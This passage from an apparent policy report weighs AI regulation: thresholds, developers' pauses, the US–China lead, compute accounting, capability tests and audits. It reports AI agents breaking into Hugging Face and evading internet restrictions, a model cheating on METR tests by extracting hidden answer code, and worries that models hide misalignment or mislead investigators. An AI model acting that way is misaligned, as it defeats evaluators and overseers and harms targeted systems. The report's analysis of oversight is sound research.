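The most useful lesson for AI is that a developer just below a regulatory threshold, such as $10^{25}$ operations or $500 million in revenue, could decide to stay there. Increasing duties gradually above the threshold would give it less reason to do so, but would make the law more complicated.

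### Carbon, reactors and aircraft

The economists Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that some regulations, such as environmental ones, can encourage innovation. In the strongest form of this idea, known as the *Porter hypothesis*, the innovations can more than offset the cost of complying.

In *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016), Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre compared companies regulated under the EU's carbon market with similar companies outside it, which was possible because the market covers only industrial sites above certain sizes. The regulated companies increased their low-carbon innovation by as much as 10%, with no sign that they patented less in other fields. This is good evidence that a rule can redirect research without reducing it, but patent data don't show whether the companies were better off financially.

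An AI law could try to do the same for safety research. But a factory can measure its carbon emissions, while an AI developer has no equally good measure of how dangerous a model is. The developer might put its effort into whatever the regulator measured, even if that did not make its models safer.

People who think safety rules can stop a technology often cite nuclear power. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined five decades of American data. Later plants of the same design cost more than the first, even though experience should have made them cheaper. More than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only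 part of that increase.

Regulation was therefore not the only cause of the higher costs, though it may also have contributed to some of the soft costs, since supervisors and engineers have to deal with new requirements. The study provides little evidence about the cost of an ordinary AI audit. It is more useful as a warning about rules that change midway through a long project, though a training run takes months and a reactor takes many years.

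Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, cites civil aviation as an industry where strict safety rules coexist with continuing innovation, according to the Free Press Journal. Aviation shows that mandatory testing and incident reporting need not end progress. But a crash is hard to hide, investigators can often find its cause, and an aircraft cannot detect a test and change its behaviour, as an AI model might. Regulators also had decades to learn while aircraft improved fairly slowly.

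Aviation rules have blocked some kinds of progress as well. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of sonic booms, and airliners today fly no faster than they did then, though they have become much safer and more efficient. High costs also held supersonic travel back.

### What AI rules did in China

There is less evidence about AI rules themselves, and some of the most direct comes from China. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that companies there delayed model releases for three to six months in 2023 while they waited for regulators to write rules for generative AI and work through the first approvals, which were in effect licences. The process has since become more like registration, but companies still have to run and submit a long series of tests, and most of the work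 concerns political and social content.

Sheehan's account fits the pattern of a single delay followed by a lasting burden. The delay does not seem to have slowed development permanently, since DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). Sheehan's account is an expert's recollection and not a controlled comparison, and developers may have kept training models while they waited to release them. The account also shows that a rule can redirect effort without making anyone safer, because the hours engineers spend checking what a chatbot says about politics do nothing to stop it from hacking a bank.

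### Hanson's argument about scope

The economist Robin Hanson is less concerned about what AI regulation costs at first than about how far it will spread. In September 2026 he argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions had fallen about tenfold a year over the previous four years, with a plausible range from threefold to thirtyfold. If a given level of ability costs $1 billion today, this is what it would cost later:

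| Fall per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $333 million | $111 million | $37 million |
| 10-fold | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| 30-fold | $33 million | $1.1 million | $37,000 |

As the cost falls, more countries, companies and other organisations can make, buy or rent AI of that power, so a regulator who wants to keep the limit where it is has to cover more of them. Watching specialised chips and data centres might be enough at first, but later people could use other hardware. Hanson also sees no natural line between AI and other software, and says many agencies slowly expand their scope even when technology and public opinion stay the same. He thinks there is a real risk that an AI agency would end up covering most software and hardware.

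He also doubts that the regulation people call a "pause" would be temporary. He sees little reason to expect dramatic improvements in controlling AI soon, so regulators could stay worried for a long time. People mostly learn to control things by trying to control examples of them, so preventing powerful AI from existing would slow that learning.

One way to avoid the expansion is to regulate only the most capable models of the day and leave older levels of ability unregulated. Hanson accepts that this might make sense if stronger systems could restrain weaker ones. But he argues that if the rule holds the strongest models back, more developers will catch up and fall under it. Even a rule that controlled only who could build these models, and how, would soon have to bind many countries. In his view that amounts to a world government, whereas existing global regulators can mostly only scold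 or nudge.

A simple calculation shows when his reply works. Suppose that without regulation the best model always costs $1 billion to build, because developers use every gain in efficiency to make a stronger one. If a rule holds the frontier to a fraction $s$ of its usual speed, and costs fall tenfold a year, matching the best model after $t$ years costs

$$\$1\text{ billion} \times 10^{-(1-s)t}.$$

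| Speed of the frontier under the rule | Cost of matching it after 2 years |
|---|---|
| Full speed | $1 billion |
| Three-quarters speed | $316 million |
| Half speed | $100 million |
| Complete halt | $10 million |

A halt would bring many more developers under the rule within two years, while a mild slowdown would bring in only a few more. Hanson's reply is therefore a strong objection to a long halt but a much weaker one to pacing.

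His tenfold figure also measures the cost of answering questions, which may fall faster than the cost of building a frontier model from scratch. Renting a model for a few dollars does not make someone a developer, and a regulator can deal with the company that runs the model. That approach fails once a developer has published the model's weights, because anyone with enough hardware can then run a copy.

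Regulating only the best models has a drawback that the calculation doesn't include. A model that can break into a hospital's computers is still dangerous after a better one appears, unless the hospital has improved its defences. Lawmakers have to choose between a fixed limit, whose reach grows in the way Hanson describes, and a moving one, which lets dangerous abilities spread.

Hanson also says regulation works best when it responds to concrete cases and when technology is stable, and that AI regulation does badly on both counts. He is right that AI isn't stable, but lawmakers already had a concrete case when he wrote, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. His point about learning is an argument against a ban on powerful AI but not against a waiting period, during which researchers would have a new model to study. A reader commented on his post that nearly half the risk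 of an unregulated race comes from foolish mistakes, which companies could avoid if they took more time to apply what they already know about safety. OpenAI's decision to resume its evaluations two days after the July outage supports that view.

Hanson accepts that a bad enough problem can justify unreliable and damaging remedies, and he does not claim that his argument settles the matter. He says the key question is how bad and urgent the danger from AI is.

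### What the developers' own pauses cost

Several developers stopped part of their work in 2026, so there is some direct evidence of what a stop costs.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days after that run began, OpenAI started to release GPT-6 Astra. In late September, after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported. It set no end date and said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

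The August pause shows that a leading developer can stop important work for a couple of weeks, restart it and still release a major model soon after. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the slowdown had hurt the company's competitive position, according to the Free Press Journal. That is believable, but he had an interest in saying so because he was asking for rules that would also slow his rivals.

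Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced its six-week delay of pretraining, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors didn't panic, but the rise doesn't prove that they liked the delay. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. And Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month.

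Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June may better show what a developer loses through a delay. Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. In this industry, four months is long enough for a competitor to catch up. The six-week delay did not interrupt the company's sales in the same way, and Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

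Six weeks is also small compared with the recent speedup in AI progress. According to WSOC-TV, METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly with the help of AI. At that speed, a year minus six weeks would still bring about as much progress as 21 months at the old pace.

A legally required pause would probably hurt developers more than these voluntary ones, which the companies timed themselves and could end whenever they liked. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's pause, because only the company knows when it had planned to start pretraining. A law could force a developer to stop at a much worse time. But it would also bind the developer's competitors, so each company would lose less ground to the others. The voluntary pauses don't show how much ground they would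 lose to companies the law could not reach.

### Whether slowing down hands China the lead

The main political argument against slowing down is that China would not. Trump told reporters in September, "We're leading China in AI," and said he wanted to keep it that way, according to Garekar. Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, citing Reuters, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the US could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Sacks has said that the US is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

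Johnson's claim is about a moratorium, which few of the bills in Congress would impose. Whether a slowdown would lose the lead depends heavily on what Chinese developers do in the meantime. Let $L$ be the American lead in months, $s$ the fraction of its usual speed at which the American frontier moves, and $c$ the same fraction for Chinese developers. If $c$ is larger than $s$, the lead lasts for

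$$\frac{L}{c-s}$$

months. Otherwise it lasts indefinitely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and by between four and 14 months at different times. If American developers slowed to half speed, the lead would last this long:

| Lead at the start | China at full speed | China at three-quarters speed | China at half speed |
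|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 16 months | Indefinitely |
| 7 months | 14 months | 28 months | Indefinitely |
| 14 months | 28 months | 56 months | Indefinitely |

The rivalry argument depends on China continuing at or near full speed. Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, assumes nearly the opposite. In *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says*, Foxhall and Dey (2026) report that he compares China's AI industry to a water skier behind an American motor boat, who slows down when the boat does.

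### How ChinaTalk gets its estimate

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated in December 2026 that China was about six to seven months behind the United States in AI and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work.

The smaller number comes mostly from Epoch's measurements of released models. The larger one starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimates that *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

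According to ChinaTalk, the full benefit of following is somewhat larger. Chinese developers can also use efficiency gains that American labs have already proven, buy training data after its price has dropped, and benefit from stolen secrets and smuggled chips. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind a leader to save effort. As an example of how little information a capable follower needs, Epoch AI cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

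ChinaTalk concludes that if the US restricted its developers' compute or their use of AI in research, it would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it. Holding finished models back from release might preserve or even widen the lead, because Chinese developers would have nothing new to copy. But this would not count as pacing, because it would not slow American progress itself.

The reasoning about compute is easy to check. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, and each doubling is worth the same amount, then a compute advantage of $r$ is worth

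$$3.25 \times \log_2 r$$

months. If copying always wins back half of that, the lead would be:

| American compute advantage | Lead without copying | Lead with copying |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |

American developers could therefore give up half their compute and keep three-quarters of their lead. But if a rule left them with only a sixteenth of their present compute for development, and China kept all of its own, they would lose the whole lead.

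### Where the estimate could fail

The result depends heavily on the compute ratio. According to an undated AI Futures Project post, the United States has about five times China's compute, and China is three to six months behind. By the formula above, a fivefold advantage gives a lead of about 7.5 months, close to the gap Epoch measures. Copying would then explain almost none of China's position, and China could keep going on its own much better than ChinaTalk supposes. The two ratios may not measure the same thing, since IFP's compares the leading labs. Still, the observed gap cannot confirm the estimate, because a large compute advantage with a lot of copying would produce the same gap as a smaller advantage with little copying.

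The figure for distillation is also uncertain, and ChinaTalk itself calls the evidence behind it scarce. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict access to models. Anthropic, which has campaigned against distillation, claims that its early countermeasures have cut the data copiers can collect by 90 to 99%. If that holds up, Chinese developers will fall further behind, but a later American slowdown will slow them less because they will no longer rely on American outputs.

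The size of the current gap between American and Chinese models depends on the measure. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. A joint American and British government assessment put Kimi K3, probably the most capable Chinese model, about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Next Web reports a gap of under 3% on Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, but that percentage means little because the zero point of such ratings is arbitrary. The actual difference was 39 points, which under the Elo formula corresponds to voters preferring the American model about 56% of the time.

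An average gap can also hide smaller gaps in the areas that matter most. In ChinaTalk's view, China has copied most and come closest in agentic coding, where a model carries out long programming tasks by itself. The Chinese developer MiniMax ran a copying campaign aimed at this skill, which accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February. The same skill helps AI systems hack computers and build their own successors, so the American lead may be smallest in an area where losing it would be most dangerous.

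The 13 to 14 months describe a China that had never been able to follow American work, so they also don't measure how long the United States could safely stop. In a real slowdown, Chinese developers would keep everything they had already learned and could go on studying the American models already on the market. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Epoch measures the first, but a decision to slow down depends on the second, which has to be forecast.

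That forecast is harder to make if AI systems speed up AI research. ChinaTalk's estimate relies on the past relationship between compute and capability. If American law restricted AI-run research while a Chinese lab automated it, the lab could catch up much faster than estimated. If neither side had automated it yet, a cautious United States would keep its lead longer.

New restrictions on chips would favour America. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an IFP estimate that Chinese companies get nearly a quarter of their compute by remote access to chips abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips. If they lost all of it, the American lead would grow by almost three months under the formula, before accounting for copying. That won't happen soon, since the largest companies are believed to have stockpiles and middlemen may find new routes. But Tencent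 has already said that the shortage will slow the training of its models.

Overall, the evidence counts against the claim that any slowdown would hand China the lead. A delay of a few weeks would use up only a small part of even a four-month lead. The evidence gives much less reason for confidence that the lead would survive a slowdown lasting years. Six of the legal waits Amodei proposes could add up to 12 or even 18 months, which is more than the average lead if China does not slow down at all.

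Amodei accepts this limit and wants to make the lead as large as possible first. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none seemed to have a clear answer. She thinks fear of China makes people focus on Chinese advantages that matter little at the frontier, such as abundant electricity, which cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. She also points out that 87 of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. If no lead is ever large enough, the rivalry argument rules out every slowdown. Politicians who use it should say how large a lead would make them accept one.

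### What Chinese experts would accept

Chinese reactions to the calls for a slowdown give Johnson some support. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy. He said regulators should not curb progress over any single worry and should concentrate on making AI trustworthy, according to the Free Press Journal. Gong wants evidence and market forces to set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told Global Times that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". American politicians have almost exactly the same fear about China.

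But people who reject a slowdown can still support limits. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang warned of "serious consequences" if governance failed to keep pace with technology, The Standard reports in *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. Kendra Schaefer, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, says in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Gong wants developers to be required to report incidents, and Gao would still restrict systems that could rewrite their own goals.

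Gao's exception overlaps with the American proposals more than his general position suggests. An AI system that builds its successor without human involvement could also change that successor's goals, so a ban on systems that rewrite their own goals might cover the most dangerous form of recursive self-improvement. Agreeing to such a ban would leave both countries free to compete on almost everything else, which would greatly weaken the rivalry argument. However, Gao does not speak for the Chinese government, and each side would want proof that the other's laboratories were complying.

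## Tools for checking whether a rule is kept

Compliance by another country's laboratories is about the hardest kind to prove. A government must first be able to check the companies in its own territory, which it can do by measuring their computing power, testing their models, or sending inspectors to see how they work.

### Counting operations

Inspectors can estimate training compute from the design of a model or from the hardware. For a standard language model with $N$ parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and $D$ tokens of training text, the total is roughly

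$$C \approx 6ND.$$

Training uses about two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and four more to work out the correction. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

The hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the running time. If 10,000 chips can each do $10^{15}$ operations per second and run at 40% of that for 100 days, they do about $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The two estimates draw on different records, so an inspector can use one to check the other. If the estimate from a company's chip logs is three times the number of operations it declared, the company would have to explain the difference.

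Lawmakers like to use training compute because a company knows the figure before training starts, whereas it doesn't yet know what the model will be able to do. Few companies have enough compute to matter (United Nations, 2025), so officials have few to check. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), the first compute threshold was in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. President Trump later revoked the order. The EU then chose a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses $10^{26}$. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

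Neither number marks a known point at which models become dangerous. By outside estimates, the largest training runs of 2023 were close to $10^{25}$, so the EU's rule covered that year's most advanced models.

The frontier has moved since then, and so has efficiency. If better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of $g$ each year, a capability that takes $C_0$ operations today will take

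$$\frac{C_0}{g^{\,t}}$$

after $t$ years. With a threefold improvement each year, a capability that needs $10^{25}$ operations today needs about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ in two years and $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ in four. A developer could then match a model that the law covers, use a ninth of the operations and owe nothing.

To keep covering the same capability, officials would have to lower the threshold ninefold every two years, which would bring in more and more developers, as Hanson predicts. A fixed threshold would also become too broad, because companies keep buying chips and unremarkable models start to pass $10^{25}$. The EU can deal with part of this problem by designating smaller models individually, a power that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts with the American bills. But officials can only designate a small model if they know what it can do, and they can't learn that from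 compute accounting.

A further problem is that developers now get more out of a model by spending more compute on running it. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences depend on whether they do this for customers or inside the lab as part of a more complex training programme. When a customer pays for a model to work longer on a problem, the model's abilities may grow while its total training compute stays the same. Inside the lab, a company could run one model for months to write and grade training material for the next, and the law would have to say whether that compute counts as training.

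### What the compute is for

To check compliance with California's proposed cap on AI-run research, inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as the total computing use. The same chips can run a model that answers customers in the morning and produces training data in the afternoon, and both tasks involve generating text.

Customer use leaves evidence outside the company, such as contracts, payments and customers who can confirm what they bought, so a rule setting a minimum share for outside customers is easier to check than one setting a maximum share for research. Use by the company's own engineers is harder to classify, because when they use its coding assistant they may be fixing the billing system or building the next model. Lifland and colleagues prefer a ceiling on risk, and say that auditors enforcing it would need to tell which interactions involve automating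 AI research.

Compute that is hard to classify could easily exceed the limit. OpenAI spends 20% of its compute monitoring its own systems, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Under the example shares that Lifland and colleagues suggest, a company would have only 5% left for everything besides serving customers and published safety work. If the company could choose how to classify the monitoring of its research agents, that choice would matter far more than the 5%. In late 2026, an inspector with access to company records could feasibly count total compute, but sorting it by purpose was mostly an idea.

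### How METR's test reached its ceiling

Capability tests avoid the problem of efficiency because they measure the finished model. The best known is METR's time-horizon test, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it uses expert estimates instead. It then gives the model a set of software tools, runs it six times on each task and fits the curve described earlier. Software and human reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

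The 50% horizon reflects average success across tasks, so a model can be completely reliable at some dangerous task near that length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also varies by type of work. In a January post on the method's limits, METR (2026) put it 40 to 100 times lower for computer use that depends on vision than for software. A model with a 20-hour horizon on software tasks might therefore have a horizon of only 12 to 30 minutes on visual computer use.

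A test like this can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if it includes tasks the model fails (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In January, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But only five of the 228 were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR could say only that its horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours.

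The human times are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

Cheating made the results even less certain. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs:

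| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring honest work. But a model that cheats might have been able to do the task properly, and breaking into a test is itself a skill that worries regulators. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. If a law restricted models with a time horizon above 40 hours, it would cover Sol under two of the three scoring rules, so officials would have to choose the rule before they saw the result.

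METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had given it. This judgment was probably sensible, but it relied partly on the developer's own data.

On 20 November, METR published a new suite with much longer tasks, so the old ceiling no longer applies (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites The Information. At that rate, even a suite that could measure horizons of up to four working weeks would last only about seven months. Timing three experts on one four-week task would take 480 hours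 of paid work.

METR also added tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Tasks like these may be a better guide than long coding problems to whether AI could run its own research, but their scores would be harder to defend in court because they are the opinions of METR's staff.

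Capability tests don't show how a model will behave when nobody is testing it. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it, and it thinks no ordinary test before release could show whether they had. Evaluators need access to the company's internal systems to find out.

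### What auditors can establish

In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic thinks evaluators need expertise, independence, enough access and the freedom to publish. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the access has to cover how the company trained its models and how the safeguards work, and the expertise includes recognising when a test has failed because a model was only pretending to be aligned.

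Most evaluators get much less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. METR doesn't need approval, but Anthropic can make it redact information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are better than those for the Sol evaluation in June, when OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR warned readers then not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight".

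A METR review published on 5 November shows what auditors can find with good access. Over 11 weeks, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It found that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. METR's was higher partly because it also had data from unreleased Anthropic models.

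METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Outsiders could not have found this understatement by testing public models. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the findings alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Auditors can therefore check a company's statements and thresholds against its records, which is most of what a regulator would need to enforce the company's promises.

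Auditors can't certify that a model is safe, because they depend on the same tests as everyone else. If nobody can reliably tell whether a model is hiding its aims, auditors can confirm only that the company ran the tests it said it would.

The public also has to trust the auditors. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right about the danger, but a regulator could still read what the public can't. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that companies file a full version of their safety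 reports confidentially, so that officials can judge the redactions.

Another weak point is that METR uses computing credits provided by the companies, although it takes donations and charges them nothing. Its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of credits that OpenAI supplied free, according to TNW. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report, called the work a "slop-vestigation". METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although a version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

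Companies also choose their own evaluators. Khan mentions rotating auditors and selecting them independently as standard remedies when companies pay for their own audits. She also questions whether a private auditing industry is necessary. The United States has only about five frontier developers, so government staff could do the assessments themselves, which might be quicker to arrange and easier to keep independent.

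### California a year after SB 53

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Each violation can cost a developer up to $1 million.

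The law did much less to help the state find violations. ARI complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 and then removed it, according to CSIS. New York's legislators also dropped it from their RAISE Act, while Illinois required it in SB 315.

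*Trust but Verify* (10 November 2026), by Scott Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes California's SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later rules. Under the law, companies design and disclose their own risk management, and public bodies check their claims. A year on, the report finds that the checking still needs work. It says California has to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. Singer and colleagues still consider the law a critical first step, and want the state to settle details such as how much a safety framework must contain and how officials should sort incident reports.

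Few people can do this work. Since they contributed to the Carnegie report, one writer has moved to Anthropic, another has moved to the state office that receives incident reports under SB 53, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

California has since passed SB 813, which requires the state to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028. A second law creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state's November recommendations would require independent testing from training through deployment. If they became law in 2027, companies might need verifiers before the state had certified any.

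The EU established a panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026. TNW reports that if the panel formally warns of a specific risk from a general-purpose model, the Commission can use its investigative powers. That gives the experts a route to enforcement that METR lacks, but they still have to learn about the risk first.

### What OpenAI's framework depends on

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law with mandatory evaluations before release, transparency reports, yearly audits and a ban on government use of unevaluated frontier systems. Khan, of the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, went through the proposal line by line to see what it would take to work. She found that its most important requirements depend on methods and deliverables that do not yet exist.

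OpenAI wants companies to assess progress towards recursive self-improvement and the risk of losing control of a model, but the field has no agreed way to measure either. The proposal doesn't define "severe risk", although its rules on evaluation, liability and whistleblowers all use the term. It also relies on qualified auditors, and very few exist. CAISI would fill these gaps later, working with the companies it is meant to measure. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement also decides what counts as dangerous.

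Even with a good test, CAISI could only recommend changes under this proposal, not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could go ahead with the release, as it could under the American AI Security Act.

Khan thinks Congress could require transparency reports quickly, because templates already exist, and could copy whistleblower protections from other laws. Incident reporting is harder than it looks. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident. Incident reports also would not cover models with published weights, because the developer can't see what other people do with them.

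OpenAI wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. She worries most that Congress might do this first and leave the measurements for later, which would free companies from SB 53 before anything workable had replaced it.

Her finding concerns one proposal, and the science has advanced a little since June. METR's November estimate for Anthropic roughly measures one step towards recursive self-improvement. But it relies on Anthropic's own index, and if a law took effect once progress had doubled in speed, the estimate's interval would be too wide to show whether Anthropic had reached that point.

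### Checking other countries

Governments that agreed on a limit would have even less access to each other's companies. Compute is the obvious place to start because chips and data centres are physical objects. The United Nations brief says that the amount of compute and how it is allocated can be verified now or in the near future. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, to certify each country's rules for frontier AI. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips.

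This would give governments that cannot make such chips themselves a strong reason to join. The United States already controls chip exports and has officials who enforce the controls, but the certifying agency is still only a proposal. Export controls also make inspecting compute contentious, since a country that the United States has cut off from chips may see a register of its remaining ones as a target list.

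A register of chips would have to be very accurate. Suppose a country declared a million chips and hid another 50,000, or 5% more. At $10^{15}$ operations per second and 40% of top speed, the hidden chips could do $10^{25}$ operations in about six days and pass California's $10^{26}$ threshold in under two months. Smuggling on the scale that IFP estimates for China would leave far larger gaps. Satellites and power records may reveal the buildings, electricity and cooling that hidden chips need, but a country could spread the chips over many ordinary data centres.

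Finding out what declared chips are doing is even harder. Inspectors would want to confirm that a data centre was serving customers and not training a new model, without seeing the model's weights or the customers' data. Researchers are working on chips that could securely report their activity and on ways to recheck small samples of a computation, but as of late 2026 no government could base a treaty on these methods.

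### What each tool could enforce in late 2026

| Tool | What it can enforce now | What it cannot enforce yet |
|---|---|---|
| Counting total compute | Registration and reporting duties above a set number of operations, or a halt to very large training runs | A lasting limit on capability, since efficiency keeps improving |
| Sorting compute by purpose | A rough minimum share for outside customers, backed by sales records | A precise cap on AI-run research |
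| Capability tests | A duty to test models and disclose the results, or a hold on models that clearly show a dangerous ability | A fine numerical limit near the top of the test, or a guarantee of good behaviour outside it |
| Audits and embedded evaluators | A company's own promises and the accuracy of its public reports, if a regulator can act on the findings | A certificate that a model is safe, or routine audits of every developer by qualified and independent people |
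| Verification between states | Export controls on chips, and some monitoring of large data centres | Limits on what another country's chips compute, or detection of every hidden cluster |

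## Tools that reduce the danger directly

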